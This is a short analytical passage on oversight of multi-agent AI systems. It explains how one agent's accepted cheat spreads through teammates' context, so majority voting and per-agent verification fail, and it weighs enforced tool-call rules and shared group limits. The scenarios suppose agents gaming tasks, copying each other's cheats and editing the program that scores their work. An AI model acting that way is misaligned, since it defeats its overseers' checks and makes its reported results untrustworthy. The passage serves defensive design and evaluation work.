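Testing an agent alone measures how it behaves when its context contains no messages from teammates. In a group, those messages are part of its state, so the group can bring it into states that the test never covered. Suppose each of ten agents cheats on 2% of tasks when alone. If they acted independently, more than half would cheat on the same task about once in 80 million tasks, but at least one would cheat on about 18% of tasks. If the other nine see that cheat accepted and each has, say, a 90% chance of copying it, nearly the whole group will cheat on about 18% of tasks. A majority vote among the ten would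 then give far less protection than an operator would expect from the individual tests.

Verifying each agent on the assumption that its teammates behave well isn't enough, because every proof could be correct and a single cheat would still invalidate the assumption for all the agents that saw it. Testing each agent with a teammate's accepted cheat already in its context would be more informative. Modelling a large group as a whole runs into state-space explosion. Counting only the number of cheaters, which would be enough for a fleet of identical drones, loses information here because it matters which agents read whose messages.

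Rules on tool calls are less affected by agents influencing each other. An enforced rule against editing the program that scores their work blocks every agent, whatever the agents have read from each other. It doesn't prevent cheating that uses only permitted calls. A limit on the group's total needs a shared count, because 100 dispatching agents that each stay within a limit of ten flights a day can still order 1,000 flights between them.
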